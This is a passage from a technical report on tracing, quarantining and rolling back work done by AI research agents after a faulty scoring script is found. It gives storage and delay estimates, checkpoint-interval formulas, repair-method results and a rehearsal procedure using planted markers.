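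NeuroTaint, the system that follows information from one session to the next, comes closer to what a discard needs. Given lists of suspect sources and sensitive actions, it checks whether each source influenced each action. According to *Ghost in the Agent*, it first looks for the source's content in the action, comparing meaning as well as words so that it can recognise a paraphrase. If it finds none, it tests whether the agent would have acted the same way with the source removed or replaced by neutral text. The second test is needed because a source can change a decision without any of its words appearing in the action, as when inflated scores lead an agent to drop a competing approach.

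On a benchmark of 400 scenarios that the researchers built, NeuroTaint found 93.5 percent of the real influences, and 92.1 percent of the influences it reported were real. It did much better than the existing tool they compared it with. The analysis runs after the session ends and takes about a quarter of a second per step, so checking all 20,000 tool calls in the 50 sessions would take less than an hour and a half.

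Those rates may still be too low for clearing suspect work. If NeuroTaint had an independent 93.5 percent chance of finding each of the ten truly affected sessions, its chance of finding all ten would be 0.935¹⁰, or about 51 percent. Real performance could well be worse, because most of the scenarios involve planted instructions or confidential text that stands out from its surroundings, whereas a faulty averaging function looks like ordinary code. In their survey of agent provenance, Wang and colleagues also list NeuroTaint among work that had not been peer reviewed, and they advise more caution about results in this area.

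For now, influence tracing is better suited to deciding what to check first. A laboratory could quarantine everything the agents did after opening the script, rank it by estimated influence, and have people or other agents check it in that order. A low score should not be enough to release an item, because releasing it wrongly would leave contaminated work in use.

Laboratories can also arrange the work so that less of the lineage depends on the model's context. For example, an agent can have a program compute the scores and write them straight into the results table, and the system-call record then shows where the numbers came from. If the agent instead reads the scores and types them in itself, the link passes through the model and can only be estimated.

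Shorter contexts help too. Suppose a laboratory divides each session into eight tasks of 50 tool calls, and each task starts with an empty context and a short handover note. The number of possible dependencies within contexts falls from 79,800 to 9,800. If an agent opens the faulty script halfway through one task, about 25 later calls become suspect instead of 200, plus any later work that relied on the agent's handover notes. A wrong conclusion can still spread through the notes, but they are short enough for someone to read.

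## Estimating storage and delay, and choosing a level

Lists of commits, file accesses and commands take up little space. Storage becomes a serious expense only if a laboratory logs system calls or keeps many large files. Delay depends mainly on how the laboratory saves its checkpoints. The running example, in which 1,000 agents run 30,000 sessions in a month, gives a sense of the amounts.

### Storage

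Some sizes follow directly from the example. For instance, 30,000 transcripts of 5 MB each come to 150 GB. Others need assumptions, and the table uses these:

- 100 bytes for the session ID on each commit
- 200 file reads and writes per session, at 200 bytes each
- 1 KB for each tool-call record
- 200 KB for each stored file version
- one machine per agent, logging system calls at the rates Kim measured for Retro

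The prices are for S3 Standard, the default class of Amazon's online storage. Toor, who works for the storage company Cloudian, gives the 2026 rates for the eastern United States as $0.023 per GB per month for the first 50 TB, $0.022 for the next 450 TB, and $0.021 after that.

| Record | Size for the month's work | Price of keeping it for a month |
|---|---|---|
| Session IDs on 240,000 commits | 24 MB | Less than 1 cent |
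| List of file reads and writes | 1.2 GB | $0.03 |
| 12 million tool-call records | 12 GB | $0.28 |
| Transcripts | 150 GB | $3.45 |
| 1.8 million file versions, each stored whole | 360 GB | $8.28 |
| The same versions with shared blocks | About 195 GB | About $4.50 |
| System-call logs at 4 GB a day per machine | 120 TB | $2,690 |
| System-call logs at 100 to 150 GB a day per machine | 3 to 4.5 PB | $63,550 to $95,050 |

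Everything except the system-call logs costs about $12 a month to store, even when every file version is saved in full. Storage cost is therefore not a reason to prefer file-level records to tool-call records.

The estimates for system-call logs differ by a factor of almost 40. The low rate comes from the website for submitting conference papers, and the high rates come from machines that compiled software or served web pages continuously. Research agents spend part of their time waiting for a model, so their machines should produce logs more slowly than the highest rate. A laboratory can find its own rate by logging a few machines for a day. If Lee's tenfold reduction in log size also applied here, the largest logs would shrink to between 300 and 450 TB and cost $6,650 to $9,950 a month.

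How much space deduplication saves depends on the method. DVC and Git save space only on identical files, whereas some file systems divide files into small blocks, so two versions share every block the edit did not change. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on edits by coding agents. For files of 128 to 256 KiB, the data written to disk fell from 320.5 to 174 KiB per edit, mostly because of block sharing. The table applies the same 46 percent reduction, which is only a rough guide because disk writes include the file system's own bookkeeping.

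Model weights could easily take up more space than all the other files combined. If every session also saved one 2 GB set of weights, the month's total would rise by 60 TB and the price by about $1,370 a month. Sharing identical blocks between files would save little space, because training usually changes most of the numbers in the file.

### Delay from checkpoints

A full checkpoint of a working agent includes its files and the memory of its running programs. Many systems save both by copying the state of a whole virtual machine, and the agent has to wait until the copy finishes. DeltaBox, a system for sandboxes (the isolated environments in which agents run commands), is faster because it saves only the changes. Dong and colleagues found that a single step changed on average about 0.005 percent of an agent's file system and 12.2 percent of its process memory.

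DeltaBox keeps files in layers, and the agent writes only to the top one. At a checkpoint, DeltaBox makes the top layer read-only and places an empty one above it. To go back, it restores the earlier set of layers. For memory, it makes a frozen copy of the agent's process that initially shares all its memory with the original, and writes the changes to disk in the background. DeltaBox does all this after the agent finishes an action, while the agent waits for the model's next reply, so the saved files and memory match.

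The researchers tested DeltaBox on recorded runs of a coding agent working on SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs. The agent used tree search, which tries different actions from the same state and often returns to an earlier state. The runs averaged 26 checkpoints and 28 restores. The last column of the table scales the checkpoint times to a session in the running example, with a checkpoint after each of its 400 tool calls.

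| System | Time per checkpoint | Time per restore | Waiting per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | 1,072 ms | 425 ms | 7.1 minutes |
| CubeSandbox | 840 ms | 644 ms | 5.6 minutes |
| DeltaBox | 10.83 ms, during the model's reply | 1.86 ms | None |

Over 30,000 sessions, waiting at E2B's rate totals about 3,570 hours. A laboratory with slower tools can reduce the wait by skipping checkpoints after steps that change nothing, such as searching or displaying a file. In one run that Dong and colleagues examined, 77 percent of checkpoints followed such steps. If the same share applied here, a session would need 92 checkpoints and about 1.6 minutes of waiting with E2B.

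Restore times matter much less for a discard than for tree search. The laboratory in the example saves up to 12 million checkpoints a month and may never restore most of them. Even with E2B, restoring 51 sessions one after another would take only 22 seconds.

To save space, DeltaBox can delete saved states that a tree search can no longer reach, but the laboratory may need exactly those states for a discard weeks later. If an agent's programs use 500 MB of memory, each step adds about 61 MB, so keeping every state would add 732 TB over the month's 12 million steps. A more practical policy is to keep the step-by-step checkpoints until a session ends, and after that only the file versions and the transcript.

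Sessions in the example are also much longer than those in the test, where the search never went more than 15 levels deep. Each checkpoint that follows a file change adds a layer, and finding a file takes longer as layers accumulate. The Linux feature behind DeltaBox allows 500 layers, so 400 tool calls would fit, but the measured times may not hold at that depth. Frozen copies also use memory. Keeping all of them increased memory use 4.7-fold within 28 checkpoints. DeltaBox can limit their number and restore older states from disk in about 9 ms.

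DeltaBox does not restore files outside the agent's task folder or reverse changes to remote services. *PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that can reverse some remote changes. Planarian saves a sandbox's files and memory in small increments and passes the agent's requests to outside services through a proxy. Before the agent changes a row in a database, the proxy saves the old values. To roll back, it undoes the agent's changes in reverse order. It rejects any request it could not undo.

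Taking a snapshot with Planarian after every tool call added 1 percent to the completion time of nine system-administration tasks, while full snapshots added 20 percent. On 16 tasks in building and configuring software, Planarian added less than 3 percent and full snapshots added 59 percent. On 50 database tasks, which included undoing the agent's changes, Planarian added 3 percent. The tests replayed recorded runs so that every system did the same work. Adding 3 percent to a two-hour session makes it less than four minutes longer.

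Planarian's guarantee for remote services holds only if nobody else changes the data the agent uses. A results table shared by 1,000 agents would not meet this condition. If one agent changed a score and a second agent later corrected it, undoing the first agent's change would restore the original score and erase the correction.

### Delay from lineage

Checkpoints restore an earlier state, but they do not show which work needs restoring. DeltaBox could quickly return an agent to its state on day 9, but it has no record of which agents read the faulty scoring script. Lineage supplies that list but not the old files. A laboratory that wants to discard only the affected work has to plan for the storage and delay of both, and a fast checkpoint system does not reduce the storage or delay that lineage adds.

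*HyProv* (Bountris, Thamsen and Leser, 2025) measured the overhead of keeping a lineage graph up to date on a cluster of four computers. The system collects events from the software that schedules a scientific workflow's tasks and from the software that assigns them to machines. It drops irrelevant events and uses the rest to update a central graph of the tasks and their dependencies.

With 1,000 tasks and 24,185 events, half the updates reached the graph within 23 ms and 95 percent within 131 ms. These figures measure how current the graph was, not how long the tasks had to wait. HyProv used 0.06 of a processor core on average and 1.46 GiB of memory.

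Searching the graph was also quick. Listing the failed tasks and the machine each had run on took 14.5 ms for a workflow of 100 tasks and 124 ms for one of 1,000. If the time grew in proportion, a similar search through 12 million tool calls would take about 25 minutes, which would be too slow for live monitoring but acceptable in a discard.

Recording dependencies is easier for HyProv than for a recorder of agent sessions, because HyProv takes them from the workflow's written plan and does not have to find out what each task read. Agents decide what to read as they work, and recording reads by system call slowed programs by 35 to 127 percent in Retro. Bountris and colleagues also tested HyProv on artificial tasks that did not use the cluster's shared storage. Capturing the reads and writes adds most of the overhead, and their results suggest that maintaining the graph afterwards adds little.

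### How often to save a checkpoint

Frequent checkpoints take up time, but infrequent ones lose more work when something fails. The Young–Daly formula, named after two researchers who derived versions of it, balances these losses. Let *C* be the time needed to save a checkpoint, *μ* the mean time between failures and *T* the interval between checkpoints. Saving takes up a share *C*/*T* of all time. A failure destroys half an interval's work on average, which is a share *T*/(2*μ*). The total is

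*C*/*T* + *T*/(2*μ*),

and it is smallest when the two terms are equal, at

*T* = √(2*Cμ*).

Suppose that saving the whole programme stops work for ten minutes and that a serious fault occurs every 30 days, or 43,200 minutes. The best interval between checkpoints is then √(2 × 10 × 43,200), or about 930 minutes (15.5 hours), so nightly checkpoints are close to the best choice. For a single agent that has to go back to a checkpoint once every two hours, the formula gives an interval of about two minutes with E2B and about 12 seconds with DeltaBox, even counting DeltaBox's hidden work as a delay.

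The formula assumes that a failure is obvious immediately, which is rarely true of a faulty script. To a first approximation, late detection leaves the best interval unchanged, because the time before detection adds the same loss to every fault, however often the laboratory saves its work. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (Aupy, Benoit and colleagues, 2013) proved this, correcting an earlier paper by Lu, Zheng and Chien that had added the mean detection time to the formula.

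Late detection does mean the laboratory has to keep more checkpoints, because the most recent ones may all contain the fault. The proof also assumes that someone can date the start of the fault, because otherwise nobody would know which checkpoints are clean. Time stamps in the provenance record can supply that date.

Selective rollback breaks another of the formula's assumptions, that every task returns to the last consistent checkpoint after a fault. *Dependency-Aware Rollback and Checkpoint-Restart for Distributed Task-Based Runtimes* (2017) points this out but leaves open whether the formula is still accurate. As a rough correction, suppose each fault destroys only a fraction *f* of the work done since the checkpoint. The second term becomes *fT*/(2*μ*), and the best interval becomes √(2*Cμ*/*f*). If *f* is 5 percent, the interval grows from 15.5 hours to nearly three days, so good lineage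 may allow a laboratory to save checkpoints less often.

### How long to keep checkpoints and records

Even if it detects errors quickly, a laboratory needs more than one checkpoint. *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024) explains that an error detected while the system is saving a checkpoint makes that checkpoint unusable.

Aupy and colleagues give a way to calculate the number. Suppose that detection delays follow an exponential distribution, in which short delays are common and long ones increasingly rare, with mean *D*. If the laboratory keeps the last *k* checkpoints, saved at intervals of *T*, then the chance that it has already deleted the last clean one when it detects a fault is at most

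*e*^(−(*k* − 1)*T*/*D*).

The following table applies this to nightly checkpoints.

| Mean detection delay | Maximum risk with 14 checkpoints | Checkpoints needed for a risk of at most 1 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 16 percent | 34 |
| 17 days | 47 percent | 80 |
| 60 days | 81 percent | 278 |

The mean delay is the hardest number to estimate, because a laboratory knows only about the faults it has found. The middle row uses the delay from a case Kim describes, in which the administrators of kernel.org, a website for the Linux kernel, took 17 days to notice a break-in in 2011. They investigated for a month, then reinstalled the suspect servers and restored the last backup from before the attack, losing all later data. One case cannot establish an average, and scoring errors may well take longer to notice than break-ins, because inflated results can look like good news.

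Kim estimates that a 2 TB disk holds about two weeks of Retro's logs at the heaviest rates. At 150 GB a day, the disk would fill up in 13 days. If Retro had been running on kernel.org's servers with such a disk, it would have deleted the entries from the start of the attack before anyone noticed the attack.

The laboratory can store fewer checkpoints by spacing the older ones further apart. To cover 80 days, it could keep the 30 most recent nightly checkpoints and one a week from before then, about 37 in all. If the last clean state lay in the older period, the laboratory might have to go back up to six days further than with nightly checkpoints.

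Testing the state before saving it can also limit how far back a laboratory has to go after an error. Aupy and colleagues consider a system that runs a check just before certain checkpoints, so that those checkpoints are always correct and the system never has to go back further than the last one. If checks take longer than checkpoints, it is better to save several checkpoints for each check, and if checks are quicker, to run several checks for each checkpoint. A research laboratory could check its shared scoring scripts by running them on examples with known answers. This would catch a wrong averaging formula, but the laboratory would still need older checkpoints for faults that the check can't detect.

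Lineage records should be kept as long as the checkpoints and file versions, because discarding work selectively requires the lineage records as well as the saved copies. Long retention is affordable for the smaller records. A year of tool-call records and transcripts takes up 1.9 TB and costs about $45 a month to store, but three months of the heaviest system-call logs would cost $189,550 to $284,050 a month.

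Amazon's cheapest storage class, S3 Glacier Deep Archive, reduces that to roughly $9,000 to $13,000, at a list price of about $0.001 per GB a month. According to AWS's pricing page, *Amazon S3*, customers pay for at least 180 days of storage there and pay again to retrieve the data, so the class suits logs that the laboratory will probably never need. AWS also bills an extra 40 KB for each stored object. If the laboratory archived its 12 million tool-call records separately, it would pay for 492 GB instead of 12 GB, so it should combine them into one file per session.

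### Choosing a level

The expected monthly cost of a level of detail is

*K* + *p*(*N* + *L*),

where *K* is the cost of capturing and storing the records, *p* the expected number of discards a month, *N* the value of the sound work lost in each discard and *L* the labour of tracing what to remove. A finer level is worthwhile if *p* is greater than the extra capture cost divided by the saving per discard. The formula is fair only if both levels find all the affected work. If one of them misses some, its expected cost should include the damage from the work left in place.

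The break-even for moving from file-level to operation-level records depends on the following assumptions. Redoing a session costs $50, and an hour of a researcher's or engineer's time costs $100. The laboratory already records all file reads and writes, and keeps transcripts and old file versions. Operation-level recording adds ten hours of upkeep a month, and the laboratory keeps the extra records for one month.

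With file-level records, the laboratory removes 51 sessions and needlessly loses about 50 sessions' worth of work, or $2,500. Operation-level records can avoid this loss, but someone has to check the 40 sessions that never called the faulty function in case their agents copied its code. At 15 minutes each, the checks take ten hours and cost $1,000, so the net saving is $1,500 per discard.

For tool-call records, the extra capture cost is $1,000 of upkeep and 28 cents of storage. The break-even rate is therefore 1,000/1,500, or about two discards every three months. A laboratory that has one such discard a year would lose less money by accepting the needless loss than by keeping these records.

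The result changes if the file-level record links much more work to the fault. For the common results table, it linked 20,000 sessions. If almost all of them are sound, redoing them costs about $1 million and checking them costs $500,000, so finer records save about $500,000.

| Operation-level record | Extra cost a month | Break-even with 50 dependent sessions | Break-even with 20,000 dependent sessions |
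|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | $1,000 | 0.67 discards a month | 0.002 |
| System calls at 4 GB a day | $3,690 | 2.5 | 0.007 |
| System calls at 100 to 150 GB a day | $64,550 to $96,050 | 43 to 64 | 0.13 to 0.19 |

At the heaviest rates, system-call logging pays for itself only if the laboratory has a discard of the larger kind at least every five to eight months. Discards would have to be even more frequent to cover the slowdown, which the table leaves out. Kim measured an overhead of 18 to 33 percent on the heaviest workloads, with a spare processor core for logging. If each machine costs $100 a month, a third more computing adds $33,000.

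Splitting the results table is a cheaper way to limit how much has to be discarded. The laboratory could also log system calls only where the logs are most useful. If agents had to run all their scoring on 20 shared machines, the logs from those machines would record every program that loaded the scoring script. At the heaviest rates, these logs would take up 60 to 90 TB and cost $1,370 to $2,030 a month.

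Moving from commit-level to file-level records is much easier to justify. For the faulty scoring script, file-level records reduce the number of suspect sessions from 20,000 to 51, which saves almost $1 million per discard. Even if the extra upkeep costs $1,000 a month, the move pays for itself if one such discard happens every 80 years.

The choice between file and operation level is sensitive to the cost of redoing a session. If that cost falls from $50 to $25, the needless loss with file-level records is $1,250. Checking the 40 sessions still costs $1,000, so the net saving drops to $250, and the break-even rises to four discards a month. As AI work gets cheaper relative to people's time, rerunning all the dependent sessions may cost less than finding out which were sound, provided the laboratory does not need the original results and can wait for new ones.

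## Carrying out a discard and checking that it worked

A discard has nine steps: stop new use of the suspect work, define the starting set, trace what depends on it, quarantine that work, decide which of it has independent support, restore clean versions, rerun what is needed, deal with effects outside the laboratory, and record the discard. The order matters most at the start, because if a laboratory begins repairing files while agents are still reading them, the affected set keeps growing and the laboratory has to trace it again.

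### Stopping use and tracing the damage

In the running example, someone discovers the scoring fault at the end of day 30. The laboratory should immediately block access to the script and to every copy with the same fingerprint. But agents may still be building on the faulty scores, and nobody yet knows which files contain them. The 1,000 agents make about 400,000 tool calls a day, so they would make nearly 7,000 more during a 25-minute search of the records. The laboratory can stop agents from publishing to shared folders until the search ends, or run a second search covering the calls made during the first.

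The starting set should list exact file versions and sessions, the evidence against each, and the person who approved the list. The cause of the fault determines where the search begins. The method in Wang and colleagues' *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* normally starts from the step that wrote a faulty memory, but if an outdated memory survived because an update failed, it starts from the failed update. Similarly, if an agent was supposed to replace a bad dataset on day 12 but failed, a laboratory should start from the failed replacement.

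The laboratory then follows the recorded links forward and quarantines everything it reaches before repairing any of it. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for the stored memories of AI agents, including summaries, saved tool results and reusable procedures. Without the quarantine, repairs took about half as long, but every affected memory stayed available to agents during the repair.

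Zhao and colleagues also tested six ordinary memory systems, which do not follow dependencies. After someone deleted or corrected a source, or a tool the agent relied on changed, 70 to 94 percent of the affected memories stayed in use. MemoRepair left none in use, but it had a complete record of dependencies. When the researchers removed 1 percent of the links from that record, 17.7 percent of the affected memories stayed in use, and when they removed 5 percent, 61.8 percent did. These figures are roughly what one would expect if each affected memory depended on a single chain of about 19 links and stayed in use if any link was missing.

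### Keeping work that has independent support

Some quarantined work will be sound because it also rests on evidence that the fault did not affect. Wang and colleagues' method includes a check for this. The method builds a graph from a user's requests, the agent's stored memories, and the steps of the agent's run, such as claims, plans, tool calls and answers. Labelled links show which memory supported a claim, which step wrote a memory, and which memory came from another.

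The graph also contains links that show only the order of the steps. The search for affected work ignores these links, but the method uses them to determine what to rerun. It treats any affected step that came before the final answer as a possible influence on that answer, even if no dependency was recorded.

Let *B* be the faulty items and *A*(*B*) everything reachable from them, as before. The method keeps an affected step *v* if

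at least one direct source of *v* lies outside *A*(*B*).

A user's request does not count as a source, because it prompts a step but does not confirm the result. Two affected claims cannot count as sources for each other either, because both are in *A*(*B*).

In one test case, an agent updated its summary of a customer's order and wrongly changed the refund period from 30 days to 45. The search found 21 affected memories and steps. Four later memories had other sound sources, so the method kept them. It deleted the faulty summary and reran the update that had produced it, even though the update's inputs were correct. It then reran the steps leading to the agent's answer, which now gave the refund period as 30 days.

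The check is lenient because it keeps any step with at least one unaffected source, even if that source supports only part of the step. If a travel plan sets a destination and a budget, a sound source for the destination is enough to keep both. The same rule would keep a research report whose accuracy figures came from the faulty script, as long as its running times came from a sound log. A source also counts as unaffected as long as nobody has found a fault in it or linked it to one.

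In the tests, the check passed 141 of the 143 memories that might have inherited a fault, and the method quarantined none. Turning the check off raised the share of tasks repaired from 85.3 to 88.0 percent but lowered the share of sound memories kept from 100 to 98.6 percent. A laboratory should apply a stricter version to each claim separately. It can release a result if the remaining evidence is enough to reproduce it, and keep the rest in quarantine.

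### Restoring files, programs and context together

When work fails the check, the laboratory needs an earlier version to return to. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives a sensible rule for choosing one, which is to take the latest checkpoint at which the cause of the failure is absent. In that paper's system, a language model chooses the checkpoint for a single agent, but a laboratory can often choose by using the time stamps in its lineage.

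Restoring the files is not enough if programs are still running. Dong and colleagues explain that a running program holds file contents, open files and earlier results in memory. For example, a Python program that loaded the scoring script yesterday normally keeps using the old function after someone replaces the file, until it restarts or reloads the script. Its next results would be wrong even though the folder contains only correct code. Restoring the program without its files causes the opposite mismatch, because the program's memory dates from the checkpoint but the files are newer.

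DeltaBox therefore makes a checkpoint available only after saving both the files and the memory. During a restore, it switches the files, then resumes the program. A laboratory without such a system can stop every program that uses the affected folders, restore the files and restart the programs, but it loses whatever the programs had not saved. In the running example, the agents' sessions end each evening, so most of the programs still running overnight would be shared services such as databases and scoring servers.

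Databases and the agent's context have to match the files too. Guo and colleagues give the example of an agent that cleans records in a remote database and writes a local report of its changes. If the laboratory restores only the folder with the report, the database still contains changes that the restored files do not describe. In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied five agent systems and found recurring ways that rollback leaves an agent's state inconsistent.

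The agent still needs some notes from the abandoned attempt, like the summaries in AgentRewind. Yu and colleagues keep four kinds of notes after a rollback: the goal of the task, knowledge about the environment, the history of earlier attempts, and the reasons the last attempt failed. The notes leave out the agent's current state, which comes from the restored checkpoint. If an observation depended on an action that the rollback undid, the agent should treat it as needing a recheck. For the scoring fault, a note that "method A scored 0.71" could be kept as a record of what an agent once saw, with a warning that the score came from the faulty script.

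### Rerunning the affected work

Deleting a fault does not correct the conclusions that agents drew from it. In a shopping test by Wang and colleagues, a false memory listed one shop's price as $88.67 instead of $63.99, so the agent recommended another shop that charged $66.95. The agent had to compare the prices again to find the right answer, but deleting the false price left it without the evidence it needed. All six alternative methods tested failed on this task.

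The researchers compared their method with a language-model judge that reads a condensed account of the failed run and writes its own repair plan. They also tested a version of their method that reran nearly every kind of step. After each successful repair, they loaded the repaired memories into a fresh agent and repeated the user's last request. They counted the fault as recurring if the agent gave the wrong information again or left out something it should have said.

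The table shows the results for 150 tasks with GPT-4o. The numbers of tasks follow from the published percentages.

| Method | Tasks repaired | Repairs that failed when repeated | Repairs that lasted | Steps rerun | Model calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency-guided repair | 128 (85.3%) | 34 (26.6%) | 94 | 12.3% | 5.7 |
| Language-model judge | 116 (77.3%) | 14 (12.1%) | 102 | 21.7% | 9.8 |
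| Dependency-guided, with broad rerunning | 126 (84.0%) | 9 (7.1%) | 117 | 75.5% | 24.0 |

Dependency-guided repair fixed more tasks than the judge and used 41.8 percent fewer model calls, but fewer of its repairs lasted. Repairs lasted best with broad rerunning, which took about four times as many calls. A laboratory that reruns only the steps behind one wrong result may therefore correct that result but leave stored work that causes the same error again.

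Outdated memories that had survived a failed update caused 25 of the 34 recurrences, and 78.1 percent of the repairs to such memories failed when repeated. A likely reason is that the repair removed the old memory but did not always write its replacement. In a research programme, this would be like deleting an old dataset but never finishing the corrected one. The laboratory should check that a sound replacement exists and that new sessions use it.

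The judge's advantage in lasting repairs did not hold for other models. With Gemini 3.6 Flash, 9.1 percent of the dependency-guided repairs failed when repeated, compared with 10.8 percent of the judge's. With Qwen3.6-27B, 6.1 percent of the dependency-guided repairs failed, compared with 19.6 percent of the judge's. The researchers ran each configuration only once, so small differences may be due to chance. The comparison between narrow and broad rerunning is more informative because the rest of the method stayed the same, but the researchers made it only with GPT-4o.

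All this depends on a correct diagnosis and a full record of dependencies. The researchers also planted the faults, so the results do not show how often such faults arise or how easily a laboratory would find them. On 50 longer procedural tasks adapted from another benchmark, their method repaired 68.0 percent, and 5.9 percent of those repairs failed when repeated.

MemoRepair is more cautious at this stage than Wang and colleagues, who leave supported work in use. It withdraws everything downstream of the fault and returns an item only after building and testing a new version from sound material. If the new version depends on another affected item, MemoRepair repairs that item first.

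Repairing everything can be expensive, so MemoRepair chooses the repairs that maximise

Σ (*wᵢ* − *λcᵢ*),

where *wᵢ* is the value of repairing item *i*, *cᵢ* is the cost, and *λ* sets how much weight cost receives. The sum covers only the chosen repairs, and the choice has to include any other repairs that they need. In tests on records of agents using software tools, this recovered 91 to 94 percent of what repairing everything would have recovered, at 57 to 66 percent of the cost.

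In those tests, however, even trying to repair everything restored only 24.6 percent of the repair candidates after a deletion, 38.7 percent after a change of tool and 48.8 percent after a correction. These figures exclude some items that MemoRepair had already ruled out as beyond repair. Broad withdrawal is therefore safer if the dependency record is complete, but it can take a lot of useful work out of service.

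The choice of tests also affects how many faulty versions pass. In MemoRepair, the false-pass rate was 88.6 percent when the only check was whether a new version had the right format, 29.8 percent when the only check was whether the agent could still do its tasks, and zero with the full set of checks. A corrected results table can likewise have the right columns and still contain the old scores. For the scoring fault, the laboratory should recalculate a few results by hand and compare the new table with the old one. If a score that came from the faulty function has not changed, someone should find out why.

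In one test of MemoRepair, the outdated information was in the model's weights as well as in stored items. Withdrawing the stored items stopped agents from using them but left most of the learned information in the weights. Changing only the weights left 83.4 percent of later actions relying on outdated information. Doing both stopped agents from using the outdated items and suppressed most of the outdated information the model had learned. A laboratory that trained a model on faulty results therefore has to repair both the files and the model.

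### Outward effects and the record of the discard

Rerunning a step can repeat its effects outside the laboratory. If an agent calculated a score and emailed it to a partner, a careless rerun sends a second email. AgentRewind's log prevents this for the steps it keeps. For steps that must run again, the laboratory should block outside connections and let a person approve each exception.

Before the reruns begin, someone should list every submission, release, message and outside database change that came from the affected work. Each item needs an owner and a decision to reverse it, send a correction, or leave it alone and note why. A correction should identify the exact version the recipient has, so that they can look for their own work that depends on it.

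The discard itself belongs in the provenance record as another step, with the suspect versions as its inputs and the repaired versions as its outputs. The entry should include

- the starting set and the evidence for it
- the search settings and the time up to which the search covered the records
- every item quarantined, released, rerun or deleted, with the reason
- any effects outside the laboratory and what people did about them
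- the names of the people who approved the decisions.

This makes it possible to undo the discard if the diagnosis was wrong, and helps if someone later finds a fault in the repair. Links from old versions to their replacements should have their own label, because replacing an item does not confirm that the replacement is right. Wang and colleagues do not follow such links when they look for support.

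### Rehearsing a discard

A laboratory can test its records by treating a sound session as if it were bad. The session should already contain markers, which are harmless pieces of text that would not otherwise appear in the laboratory's work. Markers are useless if added after other sessions have read the output, so the laboratory has to plant them in a random sample of sessions while those sessions run. In the running example, a 1 percent sample would give 300 sessions a month to choose from.

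Different markers test different routes. A random code in a comment shows whether an agent copied part of a script. A label that the script adds to every table it produces shows which results came from running it, even if no agent opened the file. An invented nickname for a dataset can show whether an idea passed from one agent's notes to another's. None of these markers should change a result.

The rehearsal then goes as follows.

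1. Copy the programme to separate machines with no outside connections, so that real work can continue.
2. Draw a marked session at random and declare it bad. Many sessions will have few readers, so it is worth drawing several, including one whose output many others used.
3. Have one team carry out the discard from the provenance records alone, without knowing what the markers are.
4. Have another team search everything still in use for the markers.
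5. Start fresh sessions from the repaired state, repeat some of the affected tasks, and search again.

The main measure is the share of marked artifacts that the discard leaves in use. If *M* is the set of artifacts that contained a marker beforehand and *R* is the set the laboratory removed, this share is

*m* = |*M* \ *R*| / |*M*|.

If the repair edited a file in place, its old version counts as removed. A marker in the new version counts as a survivor.

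The location of a surviving marker helps explain why the discard failed. If the artifact containing the marker was never on the affected list, the record probably has a missing link. If the artifact was on the list but someone released it, the check for independent support was too lenient. A marker that disappears and returns in a fresh session may have come from an agent's notes, a running program or an incomplete rerun.

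The laboratory can also use *m* to estimate how many links are missing. If a marker has to pass through *d* links and each is missing with probability *p*, then *m* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*d*, so

*p* = 1 − (1 − *m*)^(1/*d*).

If 10 percent of the markers that passed through five links survive the discard, about 2 percent of the links are missing from the record. This estimate assumes that the gaps are random. If they all come from one unrecorded service, fixing that service matters more than knowing the average.

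If a check of 60 independent marked artifacts finds no survivors, the true survival rate could still be as high as about 5 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1 percent would take about 300 artifacts, and more if many of them came from the same few sessions. Agents may also remove a marker while keeping the work it came with, so an unmarked file may still be affected.

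For the same reason, the laboratory cannot count every unmarked item it removed as good work lost. It should check a random sample of these items to see whether each really used the marked session's output. The share that did not is the estimate of needless loss. The table shows how to interpret the two errors, assuming the laboratory draws the session that wrote the scoring script and ten of its 50 readers used the marked function.

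| Level | Result that points to a gap | Result that shows the record is too coarse |
|---|---|---|
| Commit | Markers survive in datasets, databases or the work of sessions that committed nothing | The discard removes up to 20,000 later sessions, but only ten contain markers from the function |
| File | Markers survive in results from programs that loaded the script without the agent opening it, or in work based on messages | The discard removes all 50 readers, and a check shows that about 40 did not use the function |
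| Operation | Markers survive in the output of an unrecorded tool or machine | The discard removes about 1,500 file versions that agents wrote after opening the script, but only about 60 depend on it |

In the earlier example, a file-level log built only from tool calls missed 20 of the 50 readers. If the ten sessions that used the function are spread evenly among those 50, the log will miss four of them, and those four will keep their markers. In that case, the laboratory should first record what programs read, and then try to reduce needless loss. If an operation-level record proves too coarse, the remedy is shorter contexts, as described earlier, rather than more logging.

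The team should record how long it took to stop new use, list what was affected, and finish the repair, separating people's hours from machine time spent on searches and reruns. A delay in stopping new use gives a real fault longer to spread, while a slow search often means that people had to piece together records from several systems. At the prices assumed earlier, identifying the 40 sound sessions is worthwhile only if it takes less than 20 hours of people's time.

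## Whether researchers and laboratories will keep detailed records

A laboratory can carry out a discard only if its staff and agents kept the records routinely, before anyone needed them. Most kinds of record are cheap to store, so if record-keeping lapses, the more likely reason is the time it takes people. Competition adds to the pressure, because they could spend that time on research.

### The effort at each level

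Commit-level records need the least attention. Someone sets up the session IDs once and changes the message template so that squashed commits keep them. After that, agents must put each change in a separate commit, and a person must check a sample. In the running example, reading 1 percent of the day's 8,000 commits at three minutes each would take four hours.

File-level records need declarations for any inputs that the software cannot observe. Agents can write these, but a declaration doesn't show whether an input is missing, so a reviewer has to compare it with the code or the transcript. If a researcher spent just one minute on each of the day's 1,000 sessions, the checks would take nearly 17 hours. That is full-time work for two people and, at $100 an hour, costs about $50,000 a month. File-level records would then have to save almost $1 million about once every 20 months to pay for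 themselves, compared with once every 80 years when upkeep took ten hours a month.

At the operation level, programmers have to mark or wrap each tool. This work grows with the number of tools and how often they change, so recording at this level suits a laboratory with a stable set of tools better than one whose researchers write new ones every week. System-call logs avoid the marking, but the laboratory has to restrict what agents and staff can do on the machines that keep the logs.

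Some recording systems also block actions, such as requests that Planarian could not undo or attempts to open undeclared files. Suppose these controls block 1 percent of tool calls, or 4,000 a day. If agents resolve 99 percent of the blocks themselves and a person spends five minutes on each of the rest, that takes 100 hours a month, or $10,000. With 50 dependent sessions, adding this to the cost of tool-call records raises the break-even rate from two discards every three months to about seven a month.

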